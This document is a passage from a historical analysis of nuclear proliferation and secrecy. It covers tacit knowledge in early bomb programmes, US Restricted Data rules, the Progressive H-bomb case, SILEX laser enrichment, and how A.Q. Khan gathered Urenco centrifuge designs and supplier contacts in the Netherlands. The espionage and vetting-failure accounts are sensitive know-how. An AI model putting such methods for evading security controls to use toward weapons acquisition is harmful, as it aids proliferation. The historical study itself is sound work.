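All five countries were also building an industry to produce fissile material. The Soviet Union first had to find uranium, and it obtained some from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and used prison labour to mine deposits in Central Asia, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot tell how long design would have taken if the material had been available from the start, and they rule out any estimate in months or years. Design and production went on at the same time, so if the plutonium arrived last, the designers' missing skills might not have delayed the programme at all.

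Livermore is the one case that avoids this problem, because it could draw on the American stock of fissile material. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon. Its first two tests, in spring 1953, failed so badly that one left its tower standing, and its first successful test came in March 1955. Livermore had deliberately chosen designs unlike those of Los Alamos, so its failures show the risk of trying something new without experience. Dennis uses them as strong evidence that documents are not enough, but they do not show what would have happened if Livermore had followed the documents. The first tests of foreign programmes all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi count against the strongest version of their own view.

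Flerov, a physicist from the Soviet programme, said in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) that Fuchs's documents saved the programme one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years. Glazzard (2019), in *Klaus Fuchs*, says that the Soviet test of 1949 happened largely because of him. This is compatible with the estimates if the test would otherwise have taken place in 1950 or 1951.

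Soviet scientists had a stake in this, since former intelligence officers claimed in the 1990s that spies had made the bomb possible. The scientists responded by publishing the secret record, and said the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches but had left them many problems to solve. Even so, documents alone saved one or two years, which is a lot for a programme that took four. A government would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on the recipients' lack of skills to protect it after a leak.

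What the teams worked on is better evidence for tacit knowledge than how long they took, because it does not depend on any assumption about plutonium or budgets. The British had a list of parts from people who had worked on the original, but they still had to invent and practise ways of making the parts, even though Los Alamos had solved many of the same problems a few years earlier.

The evidence that tacit knowledge matters is weaker for hydrogen bombs. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France took longer than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter most for a country's first atomic bomb.

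### Why later programmes have it easier

The first atomic bomb also proved that such a weapon was possible. Before 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced enough to spend on the American scale. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a modest research project into a crash programme. Later teams also knew that both uranium and plutonium bombs had worked, so they could concentrate on one. Such knowledge saves money and keeps a team from giving up after early failures, although it doesn't teach manual skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that it would make reinvention more likely even after a long gap.

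They also concede that people can learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or in work on conventional explosives, without ever meeting a bomb designer, and that a government or group that wanted only a crude weapon might be able to skip much of the work that earlier programmes did. In a newspaper summary of their research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that South Africa had to some extent taken this short cut.

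Over time, skill also gets built into equipment. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. This supports Kemp's point that ordinary industry now supplies much of what was once special about centrifuges. But buying equipment is not always enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite Iraq, which bought widely and still lacked skilled staff.

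Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a programme, but will make early failures more common, raise its cost and slow it down, which gives other governments a chance to respond. He advises analysts to study a programme's people and institutions as well as its materials. His historical evidence comes largely from MacKenzie and Spinardi, so his article does not independently confirm their findings. But the evidence supports his claim better than theirs, because his requires only that inexperience causes some delay.

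### Zippe's memory

Governments understood early that people carry knowledge. After the Second World War the United States tried to keep German and Austrian specialists away from the Soviet Union, partly by offering them jobs, a policy it called "denial". Physics Today's *Physicists as reparations* cites a 1949 American list of Austrians whose return home officials wanted to prevent "at all costs". The Soviet Union deported specialists to work in its own programmes, and the CIA questioned some who later returned. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* notes that one of the CIA's early reports on Soviet centrifuges was based on an interview with a returned German prisoner.

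Gernot Zippe was the most important of those who returned. When the Soviet authorities released him in 1956, they did not let him take any notes or reports. At a meeting in Amsterdam the next year, he discovered that Western centrifuge work was far behind and decided to share what he knew. "I had it in my head," he recalled, in The Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. He rebuilt the Soviet machine in Virginia from memory. When the US government asked him to join its secret programme and become an American citizen, he resisted because the offer reminded him too much of his Soviet years. *Zippe's Centrifuges* describes him travelling around Europe and the United States to show people how to make the machines.

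The ban on notes failed because Zippe remembered both the design and how to make it work. His case therefore cannot show how much of his value was tacit. Some of what he remembered was explicit knowledge, and engineers who had never met him could use it once he wrote it down in his 1960 report. The British veterans also wrote down what they remembered when they reconstructed their manual.

Documents and people need different controls. Once a file is copied, the recipient needs no further contact with its source, so a government has to prevent the first unauthorised release. Teaching a skill usually takes months or years of contact, so a government has longer to step in, and ending the contact early can still leave the recipient without all the skill it needs. But people also learn useful skills through reactor work and conventional engineering, so a rule covering everyone who has them would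 restrict much of the peaceful training that suppliers are asked to provide under Article IV of the Treaty.

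## Classifying nuclear knowledge

Classification is a legal control intended to prevent the unauthorised release of information. Officials decide what is secret and who may see it, and anyone who passes it on without permission risks punishment. In the United States, officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns or controls. Nuclear information is the exception, according to *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

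### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts nuclear information in its own category, Restricted Data, which covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when officials declassify it. The definition does not depend on who produced the information or what sources they used, so a weapon design that someone works out at home is Restricted Data from the start, or what lawyers call "born secret".

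Read literally, the definition would make most reactor engineering secret. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) narrows it with a list of presumptions. Officials presume that basic science, civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are open. They presume that detailed weapon designs are secret, along with the critical steps and components in making the material. The open category includes most reprocessing technology but not enrichment technology. American secrecy therefore restricts knowledge of the uranium route to a bomb much more than knowledge of the plutonium route.

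New information that fits the definition counts as secret until the Energy Department's director of classification decides otherwise. The director considers whether people in the field already know it, whether it would help another country or terrorists get a nuclear weapon, and whether the public would benefit from its release. The director cannot classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Officials also cannot classify information to hide mistakes or restrain competition.

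Access requires a security clearance and training. Private firms can apply for permits to see some categories of Restricted Data, but the Code of Federal Regulations deals separately with weapon design and anything marked Top Secret. The number of people with access varies greatly by subject. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reports that by late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion (the older enrichment method) and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information.

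Unlike many ordinary government secrets, Restricted Data has no set date for declassification. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, the Energy Department must review its classification guides at least every five years, and any member of the public may propose that it release information. The Defense Department must agree to the release if the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons.

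### Asking allies to keep the centrifuge secret

American officials at first left much centrifuge research open. Marshall (1959), the Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification, described the commission's rule in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*. The commission could declassify experimental work on the machine's mechanical design, but had to classify the work once it could reasonably be used to make large quantities of uranium-235. This let scientists publish early results, but the rule depended on the commission recognising when to classify the work and on scientists in other countries ceasing to publish at about the same time.

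The West Germans and the Dutch did not plan to stop their centrifuge work. A commission memo of February 1960, posted by the National Security Archive, listed German groups at the universities of Bonn and Kiel and at companies including Degussa, all working openly towards a commercial process. In 1954 the United States, through the occupation authorities, had blocked West Germany from selling three low-capacity centrifuges to Brazil, which had sent three chemists there to learn about the technology. By 1960 the occupation had ended, and the United States had to ask for West Germany's cooperation.

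The State Department expected the West Germans to hesitate to make nuclear research secret, because their neighbours might suspect a weapon programme. In *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Program*, Farley (1960) considered having Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation, impose secrecy on its members instead. But that could have given the information to France, whose security arrangements the Americans had not been able to approve.

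Commission officials visited West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain in July 1960, and over the following months the four governments reached what officials later called a "gentlemen's agreement" to classify centrifuge technology. The West Germans had insisted on confidentiality and were furious when details appeared in a trade publication. After more leaks in October, including a front-page story in the New York Times, the West German government publicly announced its decision. The Dutch followed in early 1961. Burr notes that the press coverage, contrary to the purpose of the talks, made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world.

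Much of this knowledge was already public. Zippe had written his report on the basic machine, and Time's *Atoms at Retail* had explained the principle to general readers and named him. The Dutch had also been seeking patents, which protect an invention by publishing it. In February and March 1960 the physicist Jaap Kistemaker's group filed ten applications covering everything it could think of, to strengthen its position in talks with Degussa, according to Streefland's *Jaap Kistemaker en uraniumverrijking in Nederland 1945-1962* (2017). Commercial interests could also favour secrecy. Degussa's negotiator opposed working through Euratom partly because he feared that know-how would leak from such a large organisation.

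British experts later objected that another country could use the published research to build centrifuges that were inefficient but good enough to make weapon material. John McCone, the commission's chairman, acknowledged that an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop the technology if it chose, but he thought secrecy was "worth trying". His staff accepted that secrecy could slow the spread of only the latest advances, and also recommended safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade.

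The agreement lasted, although the West Germans refused to formalize it. Industrial use of centrifuges remained confined to a handful of countries until the mid-1970s, when Khan took designs from the Netherlands. It is hard to say how much of that interval was due to secrecy. The closest thing to a measurement is Union Carbide's 1964 estimate that American know-how was worth two or three years. A country satisfied with Zippe's basic machine had less to gain from the secret improvements.

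### The hydrogen bomb article

The centrifuge agreement dealt with new research in government and company laboratories. But in 1979 the United States tried to stop a magazine from printing information that a writer had worked out without access to secrets.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. According to Judge Robert Warren's ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine delivered a copy to the Energy Department on 27 February and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

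The Act lets a court block a disclosure if the person making it has reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. But American courts very rarely impose prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance. The magazine argued that Morland had used only information that any diligent person could find. The government replied that the core of the article had never appeared in print. It also claimed, more broadly, that it could classify public facts if they threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm when "drawn together, synthesized and collated".

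Experts disagreed about whether the article's main concepts were new. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at wartime Los Alamos, swore that they did not appear in the public literature. Scientists on the other side said that the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript. In an affidavit quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, they argued that an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work out the secret from public documents.

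Warren issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, the first of its kind in American history as far as he knew. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires advanced industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build one sooner. As an example, he described how French physicists in the 1930s left an elementary step out of their account of the chain reaction, and nobody noticed for about a year.

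Warren did not estimate how much time the article would save. The gap between a country's first atomic bomb and its first hydrogen bomb had ranged from under three years in China to more than eight in France. That range is consistent with the saving he feared, but it does not prove that missing concepts delayed the slower programmes. He stopped the article because wrongly allowing it might help to bring about nuclear war, which would be worse than the serious infringement of press freedom that a mistaken injunction would cause. The same reasoning could justify an injunction against any publication with even a slight chance of helping another country, because the possible loss is so large.

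The secret soon began to appear elsewhere. Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, searched public libraries in Milwaukee and Waukegan, Illinois, and published his own articles on the bomb. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, complained in a talk broadcast by MPR (1979), Minnesota's public radio network, that the court's order barred him from even confirming or denying what others had printed. The magazine's lawyers also learned that the government had mistakenly declassified two secret weapons reports and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts the government called the essential secret.

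In June Warren nevertheless kept the injunction in place. He ruled that a declassification error did not put the reports in the public domain, and that the newspaper and magazine articles were too speculative and incomplete to count. He expected the case to reach the Supreme Court, but it never did. After other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

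The government's argument about assembled facts was stronger than its defeat suggests. Public sources described several possible designs, and a reader who did not know which one was right could waste a lot of time. Morland had asked the right questions and discarded what was irrelevant, and Warren was right to treat this as a contribution of its own. But the argument is hard to turn into a rule, because a writer cannot know beforehand which combination of public facts is secret, and an official who tells him confirms that he got it right.

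The lawsuit confirmed Morland's article, because senior officials and Bethe swore that it described real American weapons. Until then, it was an outsider's theory, and a foreign scientist would have had to decide whether to believe it. Warren's June ruling, now public, names all three concepts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people with access to Restricted Data must not comment on published material that may contain secrets, because a comment can do more damage than the publication did.

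### A laser process in private hands

Morland wrote about weapons that the government had already designed, whereas the SILEX process, which uses lasers to enrich uranium, was a company's new invention. Silex Systems, an Australian firm, began developing it in 1992, and the American enrichment company USEC bought rights to it in 1996. In June 2001, a notice in the Federal Register (2001) announced that the US Energy Secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process, which it did not specify, as privately generated Restricted Data.

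The Energy Department had to give public notice under a rule it adopted in 1998 as a concession to public interest groups, which had criticised the whole idea of classifying private work. The rule allowed only the secretary or deputy secretary to classify such work, in writing, and required the department to announce each case. Secrecy News (2001), an FAS newsletter, quoted an official who called the SILEX decision "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest it. The case shows that the government can bring a company's invention under the Act when the company cooperates, but not what would happen if an inventor refused.

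SILEX attracted attention because it was thought to be a unique case, but Secrecy News later published a correction. The Energy Department's classification director recalled at least one other case, involving a different laser method of separating isotopes. A former director believed that the government had also classified some of the laser fusion work of a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission had instructed "any person" working on isotope separation to tell it once a process had been demonstrated, so that it could advise on secrecy. Researchers could work openly until that point, as they could under Marshall's centrifuge rule.

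Classification cannot hide that a process works if a company builds a plant around it. When the builders of a proposed SILEX plant in North Carolina sought a licence, FAS and other arms control advocates objected. New Paradigms Forum's *From Rags to Enriches* describes one of their arguments, that a commercial plant would renew interest in laser enrichment elsewhere. The Soviet and other governments had similarly learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work. The industrial case for going ahead is also strong. Wald's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* argues that the technology could help Western companies replace Russia as a supplier of enriched uranium.

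### The price of delay

Secrecy changed how centrifuge scientists worked. Kistemaker arranged his own contacts with foreign colleagues until the summer of 1960, when the Dutch foreign ministry took over the talks with the United States. Streefland writes that by the end of the year, Dutch and German delegations were meeting to agree on what researchers could disclose, starting from a shared classification guide. Cooperation was also harder because Degussa had already lost interest in a quick deal with the Dutch. In the United States, according to the National Security Archive, the commission had by 1965 also restricted private industry's access to its latest centrifuge data, leaving fewer engineers able to improve the technology or find its faults.

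Secrecy can also hinder efforts to prevent proliferation. Union Carbide's 1960 findings stayed secret, so they could not correct the later belief among Western experts that centrifuges were too complex for most countries. A more open debate might have led those experts to look for secret plants in Iran and Libya sooner. But more governments would also have learned that centrifuges were worth trying, and nobody can say which effect would have been larger.

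Knoll and Morland thought that citizens needed technical facts to judge nuclear policy. Warren saw no plausible reason they needed to know how to build a hydrogen bomb. He was probably right about design details, because most arguments over nuclear policy don't depend on them. The case for openness is stronger when the secret concerns how easily other countries could get a weapon, because that affects which policies make sense.

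The case for classifying information is strongest when the information is new, few people hold it, and a recipient would need years to rediscover it. It weakens as more people learn the secret, which a government cannot reverse. A leak does not legally declassify Restricted Data, and officials can still punish people who spread it. But the law restrains only people within its reach, and it cannot remove knowledge from a foreign engineer who has read the document. American rules partly reflect this limit. Officials may classify new information in a field they have already opened, but not if it has spread widely in the open literature. The suppliers' export controls likewise exempt information that is already public.

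A government often cannot find out whether it has lost a secret. Staff at Los Alamos took the two weapons reports off the open shelves as soon as someone noticed the mistake. Warren then read sworn statements about who had access to the library, but still could not tell whether any foreign scientist or intelligence agent had seen the reports.

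## How A.Q. Khan obtained centrifuge designs in the Netherlands

The Dutch government had kept centrifuge technology secret for more than ten years when FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam, hired A. Q. Khan in May 1972. Khan read, translated and took home classified documents about several types of centrifuge before he left for Pakistan in December 1975. Pakistan later built copies of a Dutch machine and a German one.

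Khan worked throughout for FDO, a contractor to UCN, which controlled Dutch centrifuge work. UCN was the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium founded in 1971 to enrich uranium for reactors. Khan went to Urenco's plant at Almelo, near the German border, on assignment, but news reports often describe him as a Urenco employee who stole designs from the plant. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* described him as "working for the Dutch company Urenco". In June 1979 a British minister referred to allegations about access "through employment at Almelo", according to Hansard (1979), the record of the British parliament. Khan's actual employer matters because the Dutch officials who vetted him relied on FDO, which wanted to employ him, for a description of his work.

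### A job with a limited clearance

Khan was a metallurgist with a new doctorate from Leuven in Belgium, and a former fellow student who ran FDO's metallurgy department hired him. Urenco's rules required a Joint Committee of the three governments to approve anyone from a fourth country who would see its more sensitive information. *Peddling Peril*, by the proliferation analyst Albright, draws on a secret 1979 Dutch report to describe how FDO avoided seeking this approval. The firm said that Khan would do only metallurgical research, and its experts "estimated" that he would see nothing secret enough to require it. His supporters added that he had lived in Europe for eleven years and wanted to settle there, preferably in the Netherlands, but nobody followed up to make sure that he applied for citizenship. The Dutch security service, the BVD, investigated him and found nothing suspicious.

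Accounts of Khan's clearance conflict. According to Albright, a security officer at the economics ministry cleared him only for low-level Dutch information, and for nothing from Britain or Germany. *Part 1* (2021) summarises a British government file that contains two versions. In one, he was cleared only up to "restricted" and received secret Urenco documents because of a misunderstanding. In the other, he was cleared for secret material, and a security officer had to retire for not telling the Joint Committee. In all three accounts, the committee had no chance to refuse him. The Dutch investigators of 1979 thought it "highly unlikely" that the economics ministry would have approved his employment.

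The vetting was also not designed to prevent proliferation. According to *Part 1*, officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see information useful for proliferation, and they may not yet have recognised Pakistan as a risk. But Pakistan had just lost a war with India, and its government wanted nuclear weapons.

### What he saw

The limits on Khan's clearance had little effect once he started work. His colleagues liked him and came to regard him as a materials expert for the whole UCN project. Neither FDO nor UCN had a procedure to keep him away from classified information outside his own task.

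In 1974 FDO had more German documents than it could handle, so it assigned Khan, who was fluent in German and Dutch, to help translate them. He spent 16 days on details of the German centrifuge that Urenco planned to produce at Almelo, working there in a temporary building known as the "brain box", next to the factory. Albright writes that Khan had access to scores of highly classified designs and manufacturing documents, and that the staff treated him as a fully accredited member of the team. He could also enter the production area, where someone saw him carrying a writing pad.

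An early account, Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, reports that plant officials caught Khan reading secret documents he had not been assigned and asked that he go back to Amsterdam. But in Albright's account, he was transferred after he asked Urenco's suppliers suspicious questions in autumn 1975.

Khan also read classified material at home. FDO needed English versions of Dutch reports on how to manufacture certain parts, and he "spontaneously" offered his wife as a translator. FDO accepted, although she had no clearance. He took home reports classified up to "confidential", according to findings from the 1979 inquiry quoted in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), a VPRO press release for the radio programme *Argos*. Albright adds that he took home whole packets of component drawings.

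Albright concludes that Khan obtained detailed designs of two Dutch centrifuges and one German one, and information about a newer Dutch type, the 4M. Khan told a colleague he commuted with that he knew all the project's secrets and could make a centrifuge himself.

He also learned who made the parts. His job took him to several of Urenco's suppliers, and Pakistan could later go straight to firms that had already solved the manufacturing problems.

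It is unclear when Khan began collecting information for Pakistan. In September 1974, after India's nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help, and he met Bhutto that December. The Dutch investigators thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him at FDO, and British officials saw no grounds to believe that he was spying before 1975. Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him soon after he started. A UCN employee who visited German and Swiss suppliers in 1974 found that Khan had already been asking them questions. This gives some support to an earlier start, but visiting suppliers was part of Khan's job, so it does not prove that he was spying.

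### The warnings

Several people noticed something wrong, but most saw only a small part of it. The table draws on Albright and *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), a fact-finding memo by lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry. Frits Veerman was a technical photographer at FDO and a close colleague of Khan's.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A UCN employee learns that Khan has questioned suppliers | He wonders whether FDO has a centrifuge project of its own |
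| 1975 | Veerman twice telephones FDO's parent company anonymously about a foreign colleague | He sees no sign of action |
| August 1975 | A Pakistani diplomat, posing as an employee of a Belgian nuclear firm, asks about an electrical component developed for Urenco | The supplier becomes suspicious, and the news reaches UCN |
| Autumn 1975 | Pakistan's embassy in Brussels sends a French firm an order based on a UCN report | UCN connects the order with Khan |
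| Autumn 1975 | UCN officials hear Khan asking suppliers suspicious questions at a trade fair in Basel | UCN alerts the economics ministry |
| September 1976 | Veerman describes his suspicions to the parent company's directors, with a BVD official present | The BVD next interviews him in July 1979 |
| Mid-1977 | Veerman shows FDO's directors a letter in which Khan asks for photographs of secret items | FDO applies in October to dismiss Veerman |

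After the Basel fair, an official told Ruud Lubbers, then economics minister and later prime minister, that he seemed to have found a spy. Lubbers decided not to have Khan arrested straight away. He later said that he "did not think about proliferation at that very moment", and he worried that Urenco's secrets would reach its American and Japanese competitors. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work, and Lubbers ordered the BVD to follow him.

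The transfer cut off Khan's access but also warned him, and he became more careful. BVD agents found no clear evidence of spying. On 15 December 1975 he left with his family, supposedly on holiday, and he resigned by letter the next month. FDO replied with a testimonial that wished him luck in his career, "perhaps for the benefit of your country".

By then an arrest could not have recovered everything, because Khan had reportedly been sending secret papers to a Pakistani official in Europe for most of the year. But it would still have deprived Pakistan of the man who understood the papers and knew the suppliers. The best opportunity to stop him was in 1972, when the Joint Committee could have kept him out before he saw anything. Closer control of the German documents in 1974 could also have limited what he learned.

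The Dutch government did not investigate what Khan had taken. It also did not tell Britain and West Germany about the breach, although the Urenco treaty required it to. A question to Margaret Thatcher in Hansard (1980) put the delay in telling Britain at four years. In the meantime, Khan wrote to former colleagues for more information and visited the Netherlands again. The Joint Committee did not agree to review security procedures until June 1979, according to a British minister in Hansard (1979). When the BVD tried to interview Khan's wife that year, she had already left the country, according to its minutes. A long talk with his brother produced almost nothing new.

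### Frits Veerman

Veerman, who is often described as the man who could have stopped Khan, gave the directors specific details only in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left. In mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house, and more than once someone offered him a free ticket to Pakistan. According to the memo, he did make the anonymous calls that year, but it is unclear whether he gave Khan's name. Earlier in 1976 he had raised the matter with his supervisor during a car journey, but spoke only in general terms because he knew that the supervisor and Khan got on well.

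Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had warned his managers while Khan was still at FDO, but the government's 1979 inquiry dated the warning to September 1976, after Khan had left. Any claim that Veerman could have stopped Khan from leaving therefore depends on two calls whose full content nobody knows. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about Veerman, doubts that taking him seriously would have been enough, but thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have been.

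Veerman's later warnings could still have helped, because Pakistan was buying equipment in Europe for several more years. Khan's 1977 letter was also written evidence that he wanted state secrets. According to Veerman, a director said that it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got the letter and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused to hand it over and later gave his correspondence to the BVD.

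FDO told the employment authorities that it had too little work for Veerman, and he lost his job in July 1978. In 1986 the national ombudsman, who was judging the conduct of the security service (BVD), found that his dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the service. In July 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that FDO had dismissed him because of his reports, and recognised him as a whistleblower. This finding can be right without contradicting the ombudsman's, because the authority was judging the employer.

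Veerman also said that the BVD and police had questioned him about 30 times and pressured him to keep quiet. An inquiry by the Dutch interior ministry (BZK) found records of only three BVD interviews and no sign of intimidation. But much of the evidence had disappeared, including any record of the 1983 hearing where, he said, officials had pressured him. The ministry had also been responsible for the BVD. The missing records are therefore weak evidence that he was wrong, although his accounts had become inconsistent over the years.

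Veerman died in February 2021. In January 2022 the interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, told parliament that he had done his civic duty and that she deeply regretted how long he had waited for recognition (Ministerie van BZK, *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie*, 2022). She refused compensation because she could not establish that any government body had harmed him.

### Lubbers's claim about the CIA

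In August 2005 Lubbers told *Argos* that the CIA had pressed the Netherlands not to arrest Khan earlier and, in 1985, not to summon him to court again. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes him as saying that Washington always had the last word in such cases. He told the Japanese broadcaster NHK that the Americans had wanted full information but no action, so that they could follow Khan and learn about his network.

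Some evidence supports this. In December 2004, months before Lubbers spoke to *Argos*, the New York Times reported that the CIA had twice stopped the Dutch from arresting Khan, once in the late 1970s and once in the 1980s. The Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade's *More advanced Dutch Urenco nuclear technology leaked to Pakistan, Iran and Libya* (2005) summarises that report. Albright also accepts that the CIA let Khan operate in the 1980s and 1990s to gather more information.

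The evidence for 1975 is much weaker. The CIA's station chief in the Netherlands at the time told Albright that he had not known Khan's name and that the BVD had never briefed him about the case. Senior American officials learned of Pakistan's centrifuge project only in 1978. Lubbers's explanation that he was thinking about commercial rivals rather than proliferation also fits poorly with an American request to watch a nuclear network. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, cited press reports of another version, in which Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and assumed that he did not need to prosecute.

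Justice minister Piet Hein Donner said he had found no sign of American influence in the files. This did not reassure members of parliament, because Donner later admitted the criminal file on Khan was missing. A vice-president of the Amsterdam court suggested that the CIA might have taken it. The state archives inspectorate thought it more likely that staff had destroyed the file under the normal rules, but could not rule out that someone had borrowed it and never returned it. American pressure in the 1980s is therefore plausible but unproven. The Dutch probably made their own decision in 1975.

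### The public report and the secret findings

In a report on the affair published in February 1980, the Dutch government said it had not been able to establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret information or passed it to a foreign power. But the government thought it plausible that Pakistan had gained sensitive enrichment knowledge through him, and that this had saved it considerable time in setting up a pilot plant.

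*Argos* disclosed the secret version in January 2005. Investigators had concluded in July 1979 that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO. They also wrote that he might have seen drawings of the 4M, then the most modern Dutch type. The public report did not mention the 4M. According to a letter from the economics ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2005), the government published the main text of the secret report in November 2005, with names removed. It released the annexes the next month.

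The secret findings therefore described much wider access than the public had known about, but they did not prove that Khan had passed on the designs. *Argos* argued that the annexes made his access to the 4M certain rather than just possible. A handwritten list of his assignments partly supports this. It shows that he did metallurgical research for the 4M and that FDO gave him reports on its manufacture to have translated. This is evidence that he worked on parts of the machine, but not that he had the complete design.

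Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economics minister, told parliament in January 2006 that the government had kept the report secret because it named suppliers and important components, which together would have given other countries a shopping list. This is a good reason to remove names, but it doesn't fully explain why the public report left out the 4M.

Brinkhorst also said that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only knowledge of Urenco's suppliers and contacts with them, and that nothing since 1979 had suggested otherwise. Two years earlier, however, the foreign minister, Ben Bot, had written that the discovery of centrifuges of Urenco design in Iran and Libya strengthened the suspicion that Khan had stolen the blueprints. Bot's argument is stronger, because such a machine would be hard to copy from a list of suppliers. But the copies do not prove that every drawing came through Khan,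 because someone else could have leaked some.

Brinkhorst was also wrong to suggest that centrifuge technology became secret only in the early 1970s. The Dutch had classified it in 1961, so the government could not blame the failure on a lack of rules.

### The conviction and the appeal

Prosecutors announced a criminal investigation of Khan in February 1981. They did not issue an arrest warrant, because Pakistan would not have handed him over. They also opened inquiries into FDO and Van Doorne's Transmissie, a firm in Tilburg that had made steel parts for UCN. A former lawyer for FDO recalled that the company's case concerned parts it had sent to Pakistan at Khan's request while he was supposedly on holiday there.

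On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. The case rested on two letters asking a former colleague for detailed information about centrifuge components. It did not cover the documents he had read at Almelo or taken home, so no court decided whether he had stolen the designs.

An appeals court overturned Khan's conviction because officials had sent the summons to the wrong address. Prosecutors could have tried him again, but the government later argued that this would probably have led only to another conviction in his absence. Even if so, a valid conviction would have made it harder for him to travel in Europe. Without one, he could truthfully say that the Dutch courts had cleared him.

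### What Pakistan still had to learn and buy

Pakistan chose to copy a Dutch centrifuge first because it was much easier to build than the German one, but Pakistani industry still could not produce the special metals or make parts accurately enough. Khan later wrote that developing the necessary industry at home would have taken so long that the project "would have been aborted at the very early stages". He therefore bought components, materials and machinery from European firms, many of them Urenco's own suppliers. Khan's account is self-serving because it makes his contacts look indispensable, but Albright agrees with him about Pakistan's industry.

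Khan still lacked some of the know-how. In January 1976 he asked Veerman to empty his filing cabinet at FDO and give the contents to his wife, and to supply the home address of a colleague who specialised in mass-producing centrifuge parts. Veerman refused, but Khan reached the colleague anyway. Khan seems to have understood within weeks of leaving that a factory needed more than drawings of a finished part to make it by the thousand.

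The Dutch designs did not cover everything Pakistan needed. Its atomic energy commission also had to learn to make the uranium gas that centrifuges use, and set up a separate team to design a bomb. According to Albright, producing the enriched uranium was still the hardest part.

Khan's order of steel tubes from Van Doorne's involved both knowledge and goods. In late 1975 he asked the firm about tubes for a difficult component of longer, more powerful centrifuges. The firm's drawing office based its drawing on classified UCN information. Nobody answered the firm's written offer at the time, but it later supplied about 6,200 tubes to Pakistan, according to *The Khan Affair* (1980), a diplomatic cable from the US Embassy in The Hague. Pakistan's purchases are consistent with Kemp's argument that almost any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s unaided, because Pakistan was copying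 a more demanding machine.

A Dutch official told the embassy that steel tubing did not generally need an export licence, but that traders were supposed to recognise possible nuclear uses and apply for one. The economics ministry said Van Doorne's had ignored its spoken and written warnings. The firm's manager said the company had acted openly and had realised it needed a licence only when customs officers at Amsterdam's airport sent back some 300 tubes in September 1979. He called them "very common tubes" that anyone could order anywhere.

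## What foreign designs and advisers added to later programmes

Pakistan had both Khan and his documents. Iraq, Iran and Libya later obtained centrifuge designs from the same European work but depended on outsiders for drawings, parts and advice. Iraq had a test machine running about three years after it started work on centrifuges. Iran needed about twelve years to test one with uranium gas, and Libya took nearly two decades to run one at all.

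### Iraq and the German engineers

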